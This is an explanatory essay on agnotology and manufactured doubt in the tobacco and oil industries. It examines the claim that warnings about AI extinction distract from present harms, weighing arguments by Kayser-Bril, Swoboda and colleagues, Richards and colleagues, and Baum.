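# Agnotology, manufactured doubt and the claim that talk of AI extinction distracts from present harms

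## What is agnotology, and what did the tobacco and oil companies do?

Agnotology is the study of how people and institutions produce and maintain ignorance, whether by neglect, by selection or on purpose. In 1992 the historian of science Robert Proctor asked the linguist Iain Boal for a name for the subject, and Boal formed the word from a negating prefix and the Greek root for knowing. Proctor and a fellow historian, Londa Schiebinger, later edited *Agnotology* (2008), a collection of essays on military secrecy, lost botanical knowledge, racial ignorance and the makers of carcinogens. They complained that philosophers had written at length about how we know things but very little about how or why we don't.

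The best-known case in the field is the tobacco industry's campaign, from the 1950s on, to keep smokers unsure whether cigarettes cause cancer. When an interested party pays to create or exaggerate uncertainty about a finding, the result is called manufactured doubt. Oil companies later ran a similar campaign about climate change. Both campaigns now come up in arguments about artificial intelligence. Some critics compare warnings of human extinction to the tobacco companies' diversions, while some of the people giving those warnings compare the AI industry's reassurances to the tobacco companies' denials.

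### Three kinds of ignorance

Proctor (2008), in *Agnotology*, sorts ignorance by its source. Some ignorance is a native state, which exists because nobody has found the answer yet. We know little about the origin of life, for example, though nobody is hiding the answer. Scientists rather like this kind of ignorance because it gives them something to work on.

Other ignorance comes from selective attention, since nobody can study everything and choosing one subject means neglecting others. Schiebinger's chapter in the book gives an example. For three or four centuries, European ships carried useful plants home from the colonies, including the potato and quinine, which treats malaria. They left behind the peacock flower, which women in the West Indies used to end pregnancies, although the naturalist Maria Sibylla Merian had described it in the early eighteenth century. European governments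 wanted larger populations and had no use for it. Proctor thinks it quite possible that nobody ever decided to suppress the knowledge. It didn't spread, and once it was lost, nobody had to do anything to keep it that way.

Proctor argues that gaps like this may never be filled. He rejects the view that science is like mowing a lawn, where the result is the same wherever you start. Neglected research is sometimes only delayed, but sometimes it never happens because the money and the people have moved elsewhere. He cites the Reagan administration's cut to federal research on solar energy, after which semiconductor work that could have helped solar power went into hardening chips against atomic blasts instead.

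The last kind of ignorance is created deliberately, though this need not involve a lie. During the Second World War the US military discovered long magnetic stripes on the seafloor and kept them secret into the 1950s, because knowing about them helped it find submarines. The stripes were also good evidence for continental drift, and Proctor thinks geologists might have accepted that theory years earlier had they known about them. Tobacco is the case that drew him to the subject and the one he spends most time on.

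He admits that the line between deliberate and accidental neglect is not always clear. He also doesn't think ignorance is always bad. Courts have good reason to withhold some information from jurors, and the right to privacy is a right to keep other people from knowing some things about us. So showing that the public doesn't know something, or isn't attending to it, doesn't show that anyone wanted this.

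### The tobacco case

Allan Brandt, a historian of medicine at Harvard, set out the sequence of events in the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States' Written Direct Examination of Allan M. Brandt, Ph.D*, his testimony for the government in its suit against Philip Morris and other cigarette makers. Proctor has also testified against the industry, so neither is neutral, but both quote the companies' own papers at length. Lawsuits forced the companies to release millions of those papers, and the European Environment Agency points out that researchers have no comparable view into most other industries.

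By 1953 several large studies had linked smoking to lung cancer. That December the physician Ernst Wynder and his colleagues reported painting cigarette tar on the backs of mice, 58% of which developed cancerous tumours, by Brandt's account. Popular magazines had picked up the subject (*Reader's Digest* ran an article called "Cancer by the Carton"), and cigarette sales and share prices fell. Paul Hahn, the president of American Tobacco, then invited the heads of the other big companies to the Plaza Hotel in New York. Only Liggett declined, and the others met on 14 December. Several of them met again the next day, which is the date PBS's *A Council of War* gives for the gathering. Tobacco executives had avoided meeting as a group since 1939, after a conviction for price fixing, but they were now worried enough to take the risk.

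John Hill of the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton met with the tobacco executives. They had in mind a committee for "public information", but Hill doubted that would be enough. He thought a campaign that merely called the harms unproven would look self-interested, so he proposed that the industry sponsor research instead, and the word "research" went into the committee's name. Brandt's *How a PR Firm Helped Establish America's Cigarette Century* describes the options that Hill's staff considered and rejected, including personal attacks on scientists and blanket assurances of safety. The staff concluded that the industry had to take control of the science as well as the press coverage. They began by listing sceptics, and were especially interested in scientists who had some other explanation for cancer.

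In January 1954 the companies published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", written by Hill & Knowlton, in 448 newspapers across 258 cities. In it they said they believed their products did no harm and called people's health a responsibility "paramount to every other consideration in our business". They also announced the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, which would pay for research into "all phases of tobacco use and health".

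The committee, later renamed the Council for Tobacco Research, eventually spent hundreds of millions of dollars. Its first chairman was the retired head of the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson. Its executive director came from Hill & Knowlton and had no scientific training, and company lawyers oversaw its work. Its scientific director was the biologist Clarence Cook Little, who had founded a well-known laboratory and run two universities. When he was appointed, Little told the press that he was "an ultraconservative about cause and effect relationships", and he kept to that position for the rest of his career. In 1958 the companies set up a separate body, the Tobacco Institute, for lobbying and more combative public argument. A lawyer for the Institute explained that this separation would keep Little "inviolate and untainted in his ivory tower", so that he might later be useful as a witness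 in court.

The most famous document of the campaign is a 1969 memo by an unknown author in Brown & Williamson's files, which Trinity College's *Conspiring to Fight Science* lists as "Smoking and Health Proposal". "Doubt is our product", the author wrote in a passage quoted in Trinity College's *Fake News*, calling doubt the best means of competing with the "body of fact" in the public's mind and a way of establishing a controversy. The author did not propose to prove cigarettes safe, and didn't need to, since smokers can put off quitting and legislators can put off a vote if they think the experts are still arguing.

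The campaign was still going in 1994, when industry executives told Congress that nobody had proved smoking causes cancer. The research council closed only under the Master Settlement Agreement of 1998, which ordered three industry research bodies to dissolve, as *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community* recounts.

It is harder to say how well the campaign worked. In 1966, two years after the Surgeon General's report had declared smoking a cause of lung cancer, a Harris poll found that fewer than half of American adults considered it a "major" cause. Brandt and Proctor both read such figures as signs that the campaign succeeded. That seems plausible only up to a point, because a poll can't show how many more people would have believed the report without the campaign. The companies have even argued in court that the public never trusted their denials, a defence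 Proctor paraphrases as saying that they lied but nobody believed them.

### Disputing, diverting and shifting the blame

Fred Panzer, a vice president of the Tobacco Institute, described the strategy in a memo that Brandt dates to 1972 and Proctor to 1971. He called it a "holding strategy" that had never aimed at victory, and listed three parts: creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it, defending the public's right to smoke without urging anyone to take it up, and encouraging scientific research as the only way to settle the question. These correspond fairly closely to techniques that later writers often group together as "doubt". The techniques work differently, and accusing someone of one requires different evidence from accusing them of another.

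**Disputing the evidence** is the simplest tactic. When epidemiologists compared smokers with non-smokers, the industry called the results mere statistics. When mice grew tumours, it conceded only that smoke contained "mouse carcinogens". In November 1959, Surgeon General Leroy Burney was about to publish a review of the evidence in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*. Hill & Knowlton learned its contents beforehand and gave reporters statements from Little and from the president of the Tobacco Institute, so newspapers carried the rebuttal in the same stories as the review. Little claimed that Burney relied on old statistical studies without experimental support. Anyone could have found this false by checking the article, since Burney had also drawn on clinical and laboratory work, as Brandt shows in his testimony for the U.S. Department of Justice.

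**Diversion** is the subtler tactic of paying for research into other causes of disease. Most of the committee's money went to genetics, environmental risks and the basic biology of cancer, and very little to smoking. British tobacco scientists who toured the American laboratories in 1958 reported that almost all the projects funded by the committee's advisory board had no direct relation to smoking and lung cancer. Ten years later Addison Yeaman, a lawyer at Brown & Williamson, wrote that research on the disease itself helped the industry by sustaining the argument that science had to understand cancer better before it made sense to put the main effort into tobacco. The industry's newsletter for doctors ran headlines such as "Lung Cancer Rare in Bald Men", and blamed viruses, air pollution and keeping birds.

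Much of the research was sound. Some of it appeared in good peer-reviewed journals, and Brandt notes that it had to, because a committee that funded junk would have had no credibility. A biochemist could take the money and publish an honest paper on cell growth. Proctor calls such work "decoy" research, but nobody could have identified it as a decoy by reading the paper. It was a decoy because of why the funder paid for it and how the funder then used it, and establishing that requires the funder's files.

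Little also defended the policy by arguing that studies concentrating on cigarettes could "stifle or delay needed research" into the real origins of cancer and heart disease. The industry's chief scientist was accusing the people who warned about tobacco of drawing attention away from more important causes. He was wrong about the causes, but his example shows that people who are themselves diverting attention from a problem can also complain that one worry is crowding out another.

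**Shifting responsibility to the consumer** means granting that smoking is dangerous, or at least that everyone has always thought so, and concluding that smokers have only themselves to blame. Proctor calls this the "common knowledge" defence and ranks it with "no proof" as one of the industry's two main arguments in court. The companies hired historians to support it. By 2005 at least thirty-six academic historians had testified under oath for the industry, many of them on what the public knew and when, while three had testified for the other side.

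The tobacco industry's two claims, that everyone knew smoking was dangerous and that nobody had proof, fit together oddly. Its experts got around this by distinguishing popular belief from scientific knowledge. They said that folk wisdom may come first and that careful science confirms it later. A company could then tell a jury that the smoker had been warned and that the company itself had had nothing definite to warn about.

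### From cigarettes to acid rain and climate

*Social Studies of Science and denialism* gives the common account that tobacco companies developed the techniques and other industries copied them, citing Wendell Potter, who used to work in communications for a large health insurer. Brandt (2012), in *Inventing Conflicts of Interest*, stresses the tobacco industry's reliance on academics whose interests it had tied to its own. The sugar industry was paying for helpful science earlier, though, and set up its own research foundation in 1943, eleven years before the tobacco committee. The techniques spread partly because people moved between industries. According to *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda*, the sugar foundation's first scientific director, Robert Hockett, went to work for the tobacco committee in 1954.

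Naomi Oreskes, a historian of science, and Erik Conway, a historian of technology, wrote a chapter on climate science for Proctor and Schiebinger's collection and later published *Merchants of Doubt* (2010). The book is mainly about a handful of physicists who had made their names in Cold War science. One of them, Frederick Seitz, was a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences. From 1979 he helped the tobacco company R.J. Reynolds distribute about $45 million for medical research. In 1984 he and two other physicists, Robert Jastrow and William Nierenberg, founded a think tank, the George C. Marshall Institute, initially to defend President Reagan's plan for a missile shield.

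Acid rain came first. Sulphur from power stations was damaging lakes and forests, and in 1982 the Reagan White House asked Nierenberg to lead a panel to review the science. Fred Singer, another physicist on the panel, wrote an appendix questioning whether cutting the emissions would be worth the cost. Oreskes and Conway report that White House officials had the summary softened before publication. The administration kept repeating the by then familiar claim that the problem needed more research.

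The climate case resembles tobacco more closely. In 1989 the Marshall Institute published a report attributing much of the warming so far to the sun, and briefed the White House. This shifted blame from carbon dioxide to another cause, as talk of viruses and bird keeping had shifted it from cigarettes. In the 1990s Singer turned to tobacco and helped attack the government's finding that second-hand smoke causes cancer. *Science and the Production of Ignorance* (Kourany and Carrier, 2020) treats acid rain, the ozone hole and global warming as one story, in which conservative scientists worked behind the scenes to delay public recognition of the problems.

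Oreskes and Conway think these men's main motive was politics rather than money. The men had spent their careers opposing communism and saw environmental regulation as a step towards it. If that is right, the acid rain episode is not quite manufactured doubt as defined above, because no polluter had to pay Singer for his opinion, though the effect on public debate may have been much the same.

The oil companies fit the definition better. By the late 1970s, Exxon's scientists were telling its managers that burning fossil fuels would warm the planet. In *Assessing ExxonMobil's Climate Change Communications* (2017), Geoffrey Supran and Oreskes compared the staff's internal documents and journal articles with the company's paid advertisements in the *New York Times*. Among those that took a position, about four in five internal documents accepted that humans cause warming, while about four in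 five advertisements expressed doubt. ExxonMobil objected that many of the earlier advertisements were Mobil's, from before the two firms merged. Supran and Oreskes responded in 2020 with an analysis that separated the two firms' advertisements and reached the same conclusion.

In 1998 a team convened by the American Petroleum Institute, the oil companies' trade association, drafted a communications strategy that defined victory as the point when average citizens recognised "uncertainties in climate science". One member of the team came from The Advancement of Sound Science Coalition, a group Philip Morris had funded to fight restrictions on second-hand smoke. Proctor saw the tobacco industry's pattern in government as well. He writes that strategists in the George W. Bush administration tried to keep the question of human-caused warming "open", and that their calls for more research and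 precision served mainly to delay action.

### The two groups in the dispute over AI

The people who argue over this history in connection with AI fall roughly into two groups. One works on present harms, which are those AI systems already cause, such as discrimination, deepfakes, fraud, surveillance and lost work. Its members often call their field AI ethics. A typical study from this group is *Gender Shades* (2018), in which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph. The programs misclassified darker-skinned women up to about a third of the time and lighter-skinned men less than one time in a hundred.

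The other group works on extinction risk, the risk that AI kills everyone. Its members worry that companies will build systems more capable than people before anyone knows how to control them. They usually call their field AI safety, and many prefer the broader term "existential risk", which also covers a permanent collapse of civilisation or a permanent loss of human control. Many researchers care about both sets of problems, and some work on both, so the two groups are less separate than they appear in public arguments.

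The quarrel grew much louder in May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited scientists in the field. The chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, the companies building the most advanced systems, signed it too.

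## What is the distraction charge, and how do its makers use the tobacco history?

The distraction charge is the claim that talk of human extinction takes attention or resources away from the harms AI already causes. Critics were making it before the Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence statement at the end of May 2023. Early that month, Geoffrey Hinton resigned from Google to warn that AI might learn to destroy humanity. Meredith Whittaker, who runs the foundation behind the messaging app Signal, told Fast Company that his alarm was a distraction from more pressing threats. She had been an AI researcher at Google until the company pushed her out in 2019, partly for organising employees against a Pentagon contract. On 15 May, Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), both professors at the Oxford Internet Institute, complained that science fiction was passing for science and pointed out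 that experts had been warning about AI's existing harms for many years.

### How the charge spread

The statement gave the critics a much bigger target. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), a blog post published the next day, asked whether the signers really thought that current systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone. If they did, the post argued, the industry leaders among them should shut down their data centres immediately.

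In June Whittaker gave a speech in Berlin that Meyer (2023), in *The A.I. safety debate isn't just polarized*, understood as describing an attempt to divert the world from bias, disinformation and surveillance towards threats that may never arrive. Timnit Gebru, one of the two researchers behind *Gender Shades*, spoke at a digital-rights conference the same month. According to the summary in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025), she called the extinction story a diversion tactic used by the people who were investing heavily in AI companies.

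The most prominent version of the charge came from the journal *Nature*, which ran an editorial at the end of June headed "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". By Swoboda and colleagues' account, the editorial complained that doomsday talk feeds a race between countries to build AI, which encourages investment and weakens calls for regulation, and that it lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion. Huw Price and Matthew Connelly, a former and a serving director of a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, replied within weeks in *Nature and the Machines* (2023). They called it absurd to assume that people can't worry about two things at once. They also thought *Nature* should not have dismissed the danger, since its editors had not assembled expertise comparable to that of the scientists raising it.

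Emily Bender, a linguist, and Alex Hanna, research director of the Distributed AI Research Institute, were blunter. In Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, they accused corporate laboratories of publishing pseudoscience that points regulators towards imaginary scenarios, and told the public and regulators not to "fall for this maneuver". The magazine reprinted the essay in 2024 as "Theoretical AI Harms Are a Distraction". Joy Buolamwini, Gebru's co-author, was more careful. In a passage from her book *Unmasking AI* that appears in AIPressRoom's *We need to focus on the AI harms that already exist*, she objects to people who minimise existing harms by calling hypothetical ones more important, because this "shifts the flow of valuable resources and legislative attention". She adds that she does not oppose preventing fatal AI systems.

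Most of these critics are academics or campaigners who distrust the big technology companies, but Nick Clegg, one of the best-known people to make the charge, worked for one. Clegg, a former British deputy prime minister, was Meta's president of global affairs when the UK hosted an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. He called the fears about AI a "moral panic", as Fortune (2023) reported, and warned against regulating too early. The New Daily (2023) reported him saying that speculative predictions should not crowd out "proximate challenges", such as the elections due the following year. He also argued for regulating particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself, a respectable position but also a convenient one for a company that builds the technology. Oliver Dowden, then Britain's deputy prime minister, said Clegg was absolutely right to raise the point.

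Critics continued to make the charge after 2023. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, told *El País* in April 2024 that the focus on existential threats "takes the focus away from things that are really important right now". Bender and Hanna (2025) attacked technology companies' hype in their book *The AI Con*.

Academics have also begun to use the vocabulary of agnotology. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) read 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found that the papers seldom discussed infrastructure, politics or the power of large companies. They call these omissions "strategic ignorance". Their evidence is closer to Proctor's selective attention than to the plan that phrase suggests.

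### Intent and effect

Some of these critics claim that people promote talk of extinction to divert attention from present harms. Gebru calls it a "diversion tactic", and Bender and Hanna call it a "maneuver". Others, including Mitchell and Buolamwini, claim that the talk diverts attention whatever anyone intended. They can be right even if every signer of the 2023 statement was sincere.

Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, wrote in Undark that he knew and respected many signers of the statement on AI extinction risk, and thought most of them were sincerely worried. But he asked why the people who build and profit from AI were leading the call, and suggested two ways it might benefit them. First, worrying about a hypothetical threat costs a company far less than fixing biased or error-prone products. He imagined that "mitigating the risk of extinction" would amount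 to vague white papers, workshops and donations to friendly laboratories. Second, he wrote that "doomsaying is great marketing", because a technology that might end the world sounds worth buying. These are reasons to suspect a motive, but they don't establish one, because many people benefit from saying things they would have said anyway.

The critics' main evidence of insincerity is that the executives don't act as if they believe their own warnings. The May 2023 blog post made this point about data centres, and Buolamwini makes it about products, arguing that a company that fears its tools could end humanity can decline to release them. The challenge is fair, but an executive who believes a rival will build the dangerous system anyway may sincerely want everyone to stop and still refuse to stop alone. Outsiders therefore can't tell from this behaviour whether the warnings are sincere.

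AlgorithmWatch's *AI Safety Summit*, an earlier comment on the Bletchley summit, offers an explanation that doesn't involve a plot. Well-meaning technologists can be expected to find the newest systems more interesting than duller but more immediate harms. If that is what happened, those harms were neglected without anyone planning it, much as European knowledge of the peacock flower went missing.

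### Five ways it could happen

Critics propose several routes by which extinction talk might hurt work on present harms, and they often run them together.

The most obvious way that talk of extinction could distract from present harms is by taking up public attention. Journalists have limited space and readers have limited patience, so a story about the end of the world may push out one about a wrongful arrest. This assumes that the amount of attention is fixed, which people on both sides mostly assert rather than measure.

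**The legislative agenda** is more concrete, since a parliament can pass only a limited number of bills in a year. Bareis and colleagues list cases in which they think extinction talk has reached policy. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the 2023 statement's warning to the European Parliament. A Californian bill, SB 1047, which the Center for AI Safety helped draft, would have required safety tests and made companies liable for catastrophic harms. At least one of their American examples is unconvincing, because they credit the investor Marc Andreessen, among others, with moving the extinction agenda to the centre of US policymaking. Meyer reported that in June 2023 Andreessen had called the position of people who fear extinction "non-scientific" and urged everyone to build AI as fast as they could.

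The two agendas can also conflict directly, so that even a legislator with unlimited time would have to choose between them. *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, gives the example of rules against the open release of AI models. Such rules make sense to someone who fears an AI that spreads beyond human control, but they may also make it harder for outsiders to inspect the models or for small firms to compete with large ones.

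When Buolamwini mentions resources, she means that the distraction works through money. A foundation that pays for research on controlling future systems can't spend the same grant on auditing a welfare algorithm. But it might not have paid for the audit anyway.

Some critics care most about who gets heard as an expert. *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today*, a University of Washington press release about a paper by academic ethicists, describes technology leaders and "spotlight-seeking luminaries" as monopolising the global conversation. Whittaker connects this to whose injuries count. In *Meredith Whittaker on AI doomerism*, Belshaw highlights her contrast between marginalised people whom AI is harming now and very powerful people whom it might harm later. If the experts on AI risk are the people who build AI, then people misidentified by face recognition are less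 likely to be heard.

The last route is **investment hype**. Calo thought that warnings of extinction advertise the product's power and encourage American politicians to worry that China will get there first if the United States invests too little or regulates too much. Bender was still making a related complaint in January 2026. Tech Policy Lab's *Science fiction AI is nowhere near reality* (2026) quotes her saying that what companies mean by "AI" is "venture capitalists, please give us money". If extinction talk does raise investment, companies may release more products and cause more harm, but this isn't distraction, because it could happen even while newspapers covered present harms every day.

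### AlgorithmWatch's comparison with tobacco

The fullest attempt to connect the distraction charge to the tobacco history came in April 2026 from AlgorithmWatch, a European non-profit that investigates automated decision-making. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, begins at the Plaza Hotel in December 1953. In his telling, the cigarette executives decided to ask for more evidence rather than fight the findings directly. "More research is needed" became their mantra, and other industries copied it with great success.

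Nicolas Kayser-Bril, the organisation's head of journalism, says that technology companies still use this method when it suits them. In a court case in March 2026, Meta and YouTube faced accusations of designing addictive products, and their experts argued that the evidence was too weak to blame the companies. But he thinks executives do something "radically new" with AI. They claim that their own tools might one day wipe out civilisation, instead of asking for more evidence of current harm. He notes that even the nuclear industry always played down its risks.

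Kayser-Bril's account starts in March 2023, when Elon Musk and others signed an open letter calling for a pause in training new language models. The letter came from the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on existential risk. None of the executives who signed it then paused, so he suspects it had another purpose. Politicians at the time were discussing discrimination, deepfakes and polluted information, and the European Union was negotiating its AI Act, which he says companies saw as a serious threat to profits. Talk of future risks could help companies by making current risks look small in comparison, and by letting them argue that only the people who made such powerful systems could control them.

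Kayser-Bril cites as a precedent the hyperloop, a scheme for moving passengers in capsules that Musk promoted in 2013. He says Musk did so to stop a plan for high-speed rail in California. He also points out that a US government document from 2016 and a European Commission document from 2021 did not list societal collapse among the risks of AI. By September 2023 von der Leyen was warning of extinction, and seconds later she praised the voluntary rules that American companies had drawn up. He adds that she pushed to weaken the AI Act a few months afterwards, though the order of events can't show that one caused the other.

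Kayser-Bril does not claim to have found an AI industry equivalent of the Plaza Hotel meeting. He writes that the chief executives may have agreed on all this "in a secret meeting on a spring day in 2023", but that more likely they saw how powerful the story was and pushed ahead with it. He thanks Robert Proctor, the field's founder, among others, for help with the article. This suggests that the comparison interested Proctor, but not how much of the argument he accepts.

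Some of the history needs correcting. The tobacco companies called for research, but they also fought the findings directly. Kayser-Bril attributes the May 2023 statement to the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, but it came from the Center for AI Safety and hundreds of signers, most of whom were not executives. The claim that companies adopted the strategy in spring 2023 also fits poorly with the fact that Musk had called AI "our biggest existential threat" in 2014, as Bareis and colleagues note. Companies could still have taken up an old and sincere worry when it became useful, but the worry's existence isn't evidence that they did, so the charge needs other evidence.

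### Diversion fits better than doubt

Kayser-Bril compares AI firms with tobacco companies that manufactured doubt, but this is the part of the tobacco campaign they resemble least. Extinction warnings are closer to the tobacco industry's diversionary research. An executive who warns of extinction is talking about a different subject, without disputing that face-recognition software misidentifies darker-skinned women.

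The tobacco industry used that tactic in the months before the Surgeon General's report of 1964. The American Medical Association had promised to defer to the report's findings on smoking. *The Boy Who Cried Vape*, from the Center for the Study of Tobacco and Society, describes how the industry quietly arranged for the association to back out. The association's research foundation would instead carry out its own "independent" studies, with $5 million from the industry. This gave doctors who wanted to wait for the association's research a reason to do so, without anyone having to say that the Surgeon General was wrong.

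This version of the comparison helps the critics in two ways. Because much of the tobacco-funded research was honest work, they can accept that Hinton means what he says and that research on controlling advanced AI is good research, and still argue that a company could find the whole subject useful as a decoy. They also don't have to claim that the strategy is "radically new", since diversion is about as old as the tobacco committee.

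The comparison fails in two places, though. First, a cigarette company that blamed a virus was clearing its own product, whereas the head of an AI company who says that AI might kill everyone is accusing his own product of something worse than discrimination. Second, he may hope that legislators will worry about 2040 and leave this year's chatbot alone, but they might equally decide that anything so dangerous needs strict control now. Kayser-Bril's remark about the nuclear industry can also be used against the charge. If no other industry has ever exaggerated the danger of its own product to escape regulation, AI executives may have discovered a clever trick, or it may be a poor trick and they are doing something else, such as saying what they think.

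The evidence also differs. Historians have the tobacco industry's own papers, while Kayser-Bril infers a purpose from the public behaviour of executives and politicians. He may be right, but someone could have made the same kind of inference about the tobacco committee in 1955, before anyone could check it.

### AlgorithmWatch's position paper

Seven months before Kayser-Bril's article, AlgorithmWatch published a more measured argument that doesn't depend on motives. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) say the organisation takes long-term risks seriously, but they object to treating artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical system with human-level abilities in all areas, as the sole focus. They grant that work on present accountability and work on long-term safety could in theory inform each other.

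Loi and colleagues think this cooperation fails because of a way of reasoning they associate with longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should dominate our decisions. The reasoning multiplies the probability of an outcome by the number of people it affects. Suppose the future could hold a thousand trillion people and an action lowers the chance of extinction by one percentage point. The expected gain is ten trillion lives, more than a thousand times the number of people alive today. By this reasoning, no improvement for people living now could outweigh that, however certain it is. Loi and colleagues also object that dignity and rights don't fit into such a sum, and that its probabilities are only people's opinions about an unprecedented event. They conclude that the two perspectives conflict because "one framework is designed to override the other".

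This is a good argument against anyone who really sets priorities that way. It has less force against someone who thinks AI might kill everyone within a few decades. A one per cent chance of killing eight billion living people is 80 million expected deaths, even without counting future generations. They could be wrong about the one per cent, but that is a disagreement about the size of the risk.

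Loi and colleagues also say that extinction talk "conveniently" concerns risks that don't threaten current business models. If AI stays under control, profits are safe, and if it doesn't, nobody will be around to care about profits. This argument holds as long as nobody legislates. SB 1047 would have imposed testing and liability on companies in the name of catastrophic risk, which would have cost them money straight away.

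They also point to money and influence. Open Philanthropy, a foundation with roots in effective altruism (a movement trying to calculate how to do the most good), had given $336 million to AI safety research. Its fellowship programme placed a staff member with Martin Heinrich, one of four senators leading the US Senate's work on AI policy in 2023 and 2024. The web version, which also names Müller and Spielkamp, cites in its footnotes a 2023 post on LessWrong, a forum popular with people who worry about AI extinction, as the source of the $336 million. The figure is therefore old and comes from the side that received the money. It shows that extinction research has had a wealthy backer, but not that the money would otherwise have gone to work on discrimination.

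### A formal version of the argument

Critics have mostly made the distraction charge in interviews and opinion pieces, which makes it hard to pin down. Torben Swoboda, a philosopher in Leuven, and six co-authors tried to write it out as a proper argument with premises. One of them, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, the organisation behind the March 2023 letter, so at least one author has a professional interest in the charge being false. The argument can still be checked line by line, and it goes like this:

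1. Talk of existential risk has four effects. It increases hype and investment in AI. It lets technology executives dominate policy discussions while they argue for self-regulation. It leads AI corporations to frame public discussion around future risks. It leads politicians to focus their legislation on possible future developments.
2. If the talk has these effects, then it distracts from addressing the real harms that AI causes today.
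3. Therefore it distracts from addressing those harms.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true, so Swoboda and colleagues challenge the premises. For each of the four effects, they ask whether it exists, whether extinction talk caused it, and whether it would distract anyone.

Funding for generative AI did grow nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion. But they think the release of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation, since it could have caused both the investment and the alarm. They add that more investment might fund work on present problems.

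They point out that academics, politicians and civil society figures signed the 2023 statement alongside executives. They think the executives are prominent because they were already rich and powerful. Tobacco and energy executives also dominated policy discussions, usually by minimising risks. They accept that lobbying for self-regulation could distract from present harms, but regard it as normal corporate behaviour that extinction talk didn't cause. They think such talk strengthens the case for regulating now.

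Swoboda and colleagues find little evidence that corporations steer discussion towards the future. When Google's image generator produced biased and historically inaccurate pictures in February 2024, its chief executive called the results "unacceptable" and took the feature offline. That July, whistleblowers at OpenAI complained that the company had used restrictive agreements to stop staff from alerting regulators to safety risks. Swoboda and colleagues reason that a company using talk of danger as a distraction would be unlikely to silence people who wanted to talk about danger. But a company might welcome vague talk of distant superintelligence and still want to silence an employee with specific complaints about its own practices, which weakens the example.

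Among politicians, they cite California's governor, Gavin Newsom, who signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems and vetoed SB 1047. President Biden's executive order on AI also covered bias, fraud and lost jobs. They concede that the Bletchley summit emphasised existential risk, but say that international meetings naturally deal with global problems, just as climate summits address warming rather than habitat loss.

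Against the second premise, they argue that attention and resources "are not always zero-sum". Extinction talk might even draw attention to other risks, though they call the evidence for this only suggestive. They concede that there could be some distraction in practice, because the two concerns sometimes recommend different measures. Cleaning a dataset of bias, for example, may do nothing about extinction. They conclude that the charge is "largely unsupported".

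This seems right about the version they wrote down, and especially about the role of hype. But the strongest version of the charge, which Richards and colleagues set out in 2023, has different premises. They accuse nobody of bad faith, and they are unlikely to be enemies of the AI industry, since one of them, Blaise Agüera y Arcas, is a vice president at Google. They say that research on extinction risk should continue and that some of it will have immediate benefits. They object to the word "priority" in the 2023 statement. Governments, academics and funders can only do so much, so making something a global priority "necessarily implies that we will divert attention and resources" from other things. They compare AI with asteroids, which could also wipe us out, but on which we spend relatively little because the probability is low and other problems are more pressing.

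Most of Swoboda and colleagues' objections miss this argument. Richards and colleagues' argument doesn't depend on who caused the investment boom or whether executives are sincere. The deepfake bills Newsom signed show that politicians didn't forget about present harms, but not whether they would have done more about them if nobody had been talking about extinction. The formal version also leaves out research funding, where the trade-off is easiest to see because a foundation's budget for a given year is fixed.

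The objection about zero-sum attention only partly succeeds against Richards and colleagues. Their argument requires extinction talk to take more attention from present harms than it brings to them, and "necessarily" is too strong a word for that claim. A frightened public might demand more regulation of every kind, and total attention to AI could grow faster than extinction's share of it. Swoboda and colleagues show that this is possible. Neither paper shows whether extinction talk has reduced or increased attention to present harms overall, and argument alone could not settle that.

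## How do those who warn of extinction, and their opponents in industry, use the same history?

People who worry about extinction were using the history of tobacco well before the 2023 quarrel. In 2018 Seth Baum, who studies global catastrophes, published a paper about superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people. Some experts doubted that anyone could build it, or that it would be dangerous. Baum asked whether companies might one day promote those doubts for profit, as cigarette makers had promoted doubts that smoking causes cancer.

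Baum sorts scepticism by its purpose. It is intellectual when the sceptic wants to understand the subject better, and politicised when someone voices it in public to achieve something else, such as avoiding regulation. Two people can say the same thing about superintelligence, one sincerely and the other for advantage. Baum admits that the distinction is often unclear and that one speaker can have both motives.

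He had several reasons to expect a campaign like the tobacco industry's. Google, Microsoft, Facebook, Baidu and other large corporations already had projects aimed at human-level AI, and they could afford to spend as much as any oil company on spreading doubt. They would also find plenty of sincere doubters to quote. Computer scientists remembered the "AI winters", when grand predictions had failed and funders had cut them off, so many of them distrusted talk of superintelligence and thought it bad for the field. The uncertainty would also be hard to remove. A laboratory experiment can show how carbon dioxide traps heat, but a superintelligent machine can't be tested for safety before it exists, and testing it afterwards might itself cause the disaster.

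Baum thought such a campaign could work even better than the original because the people who know most about AI are those building it. He compared this to leaving research on smoking and cancer to the agronomists who grow tobacco. Some AI companies also run the search engines and social networks where people get their news.

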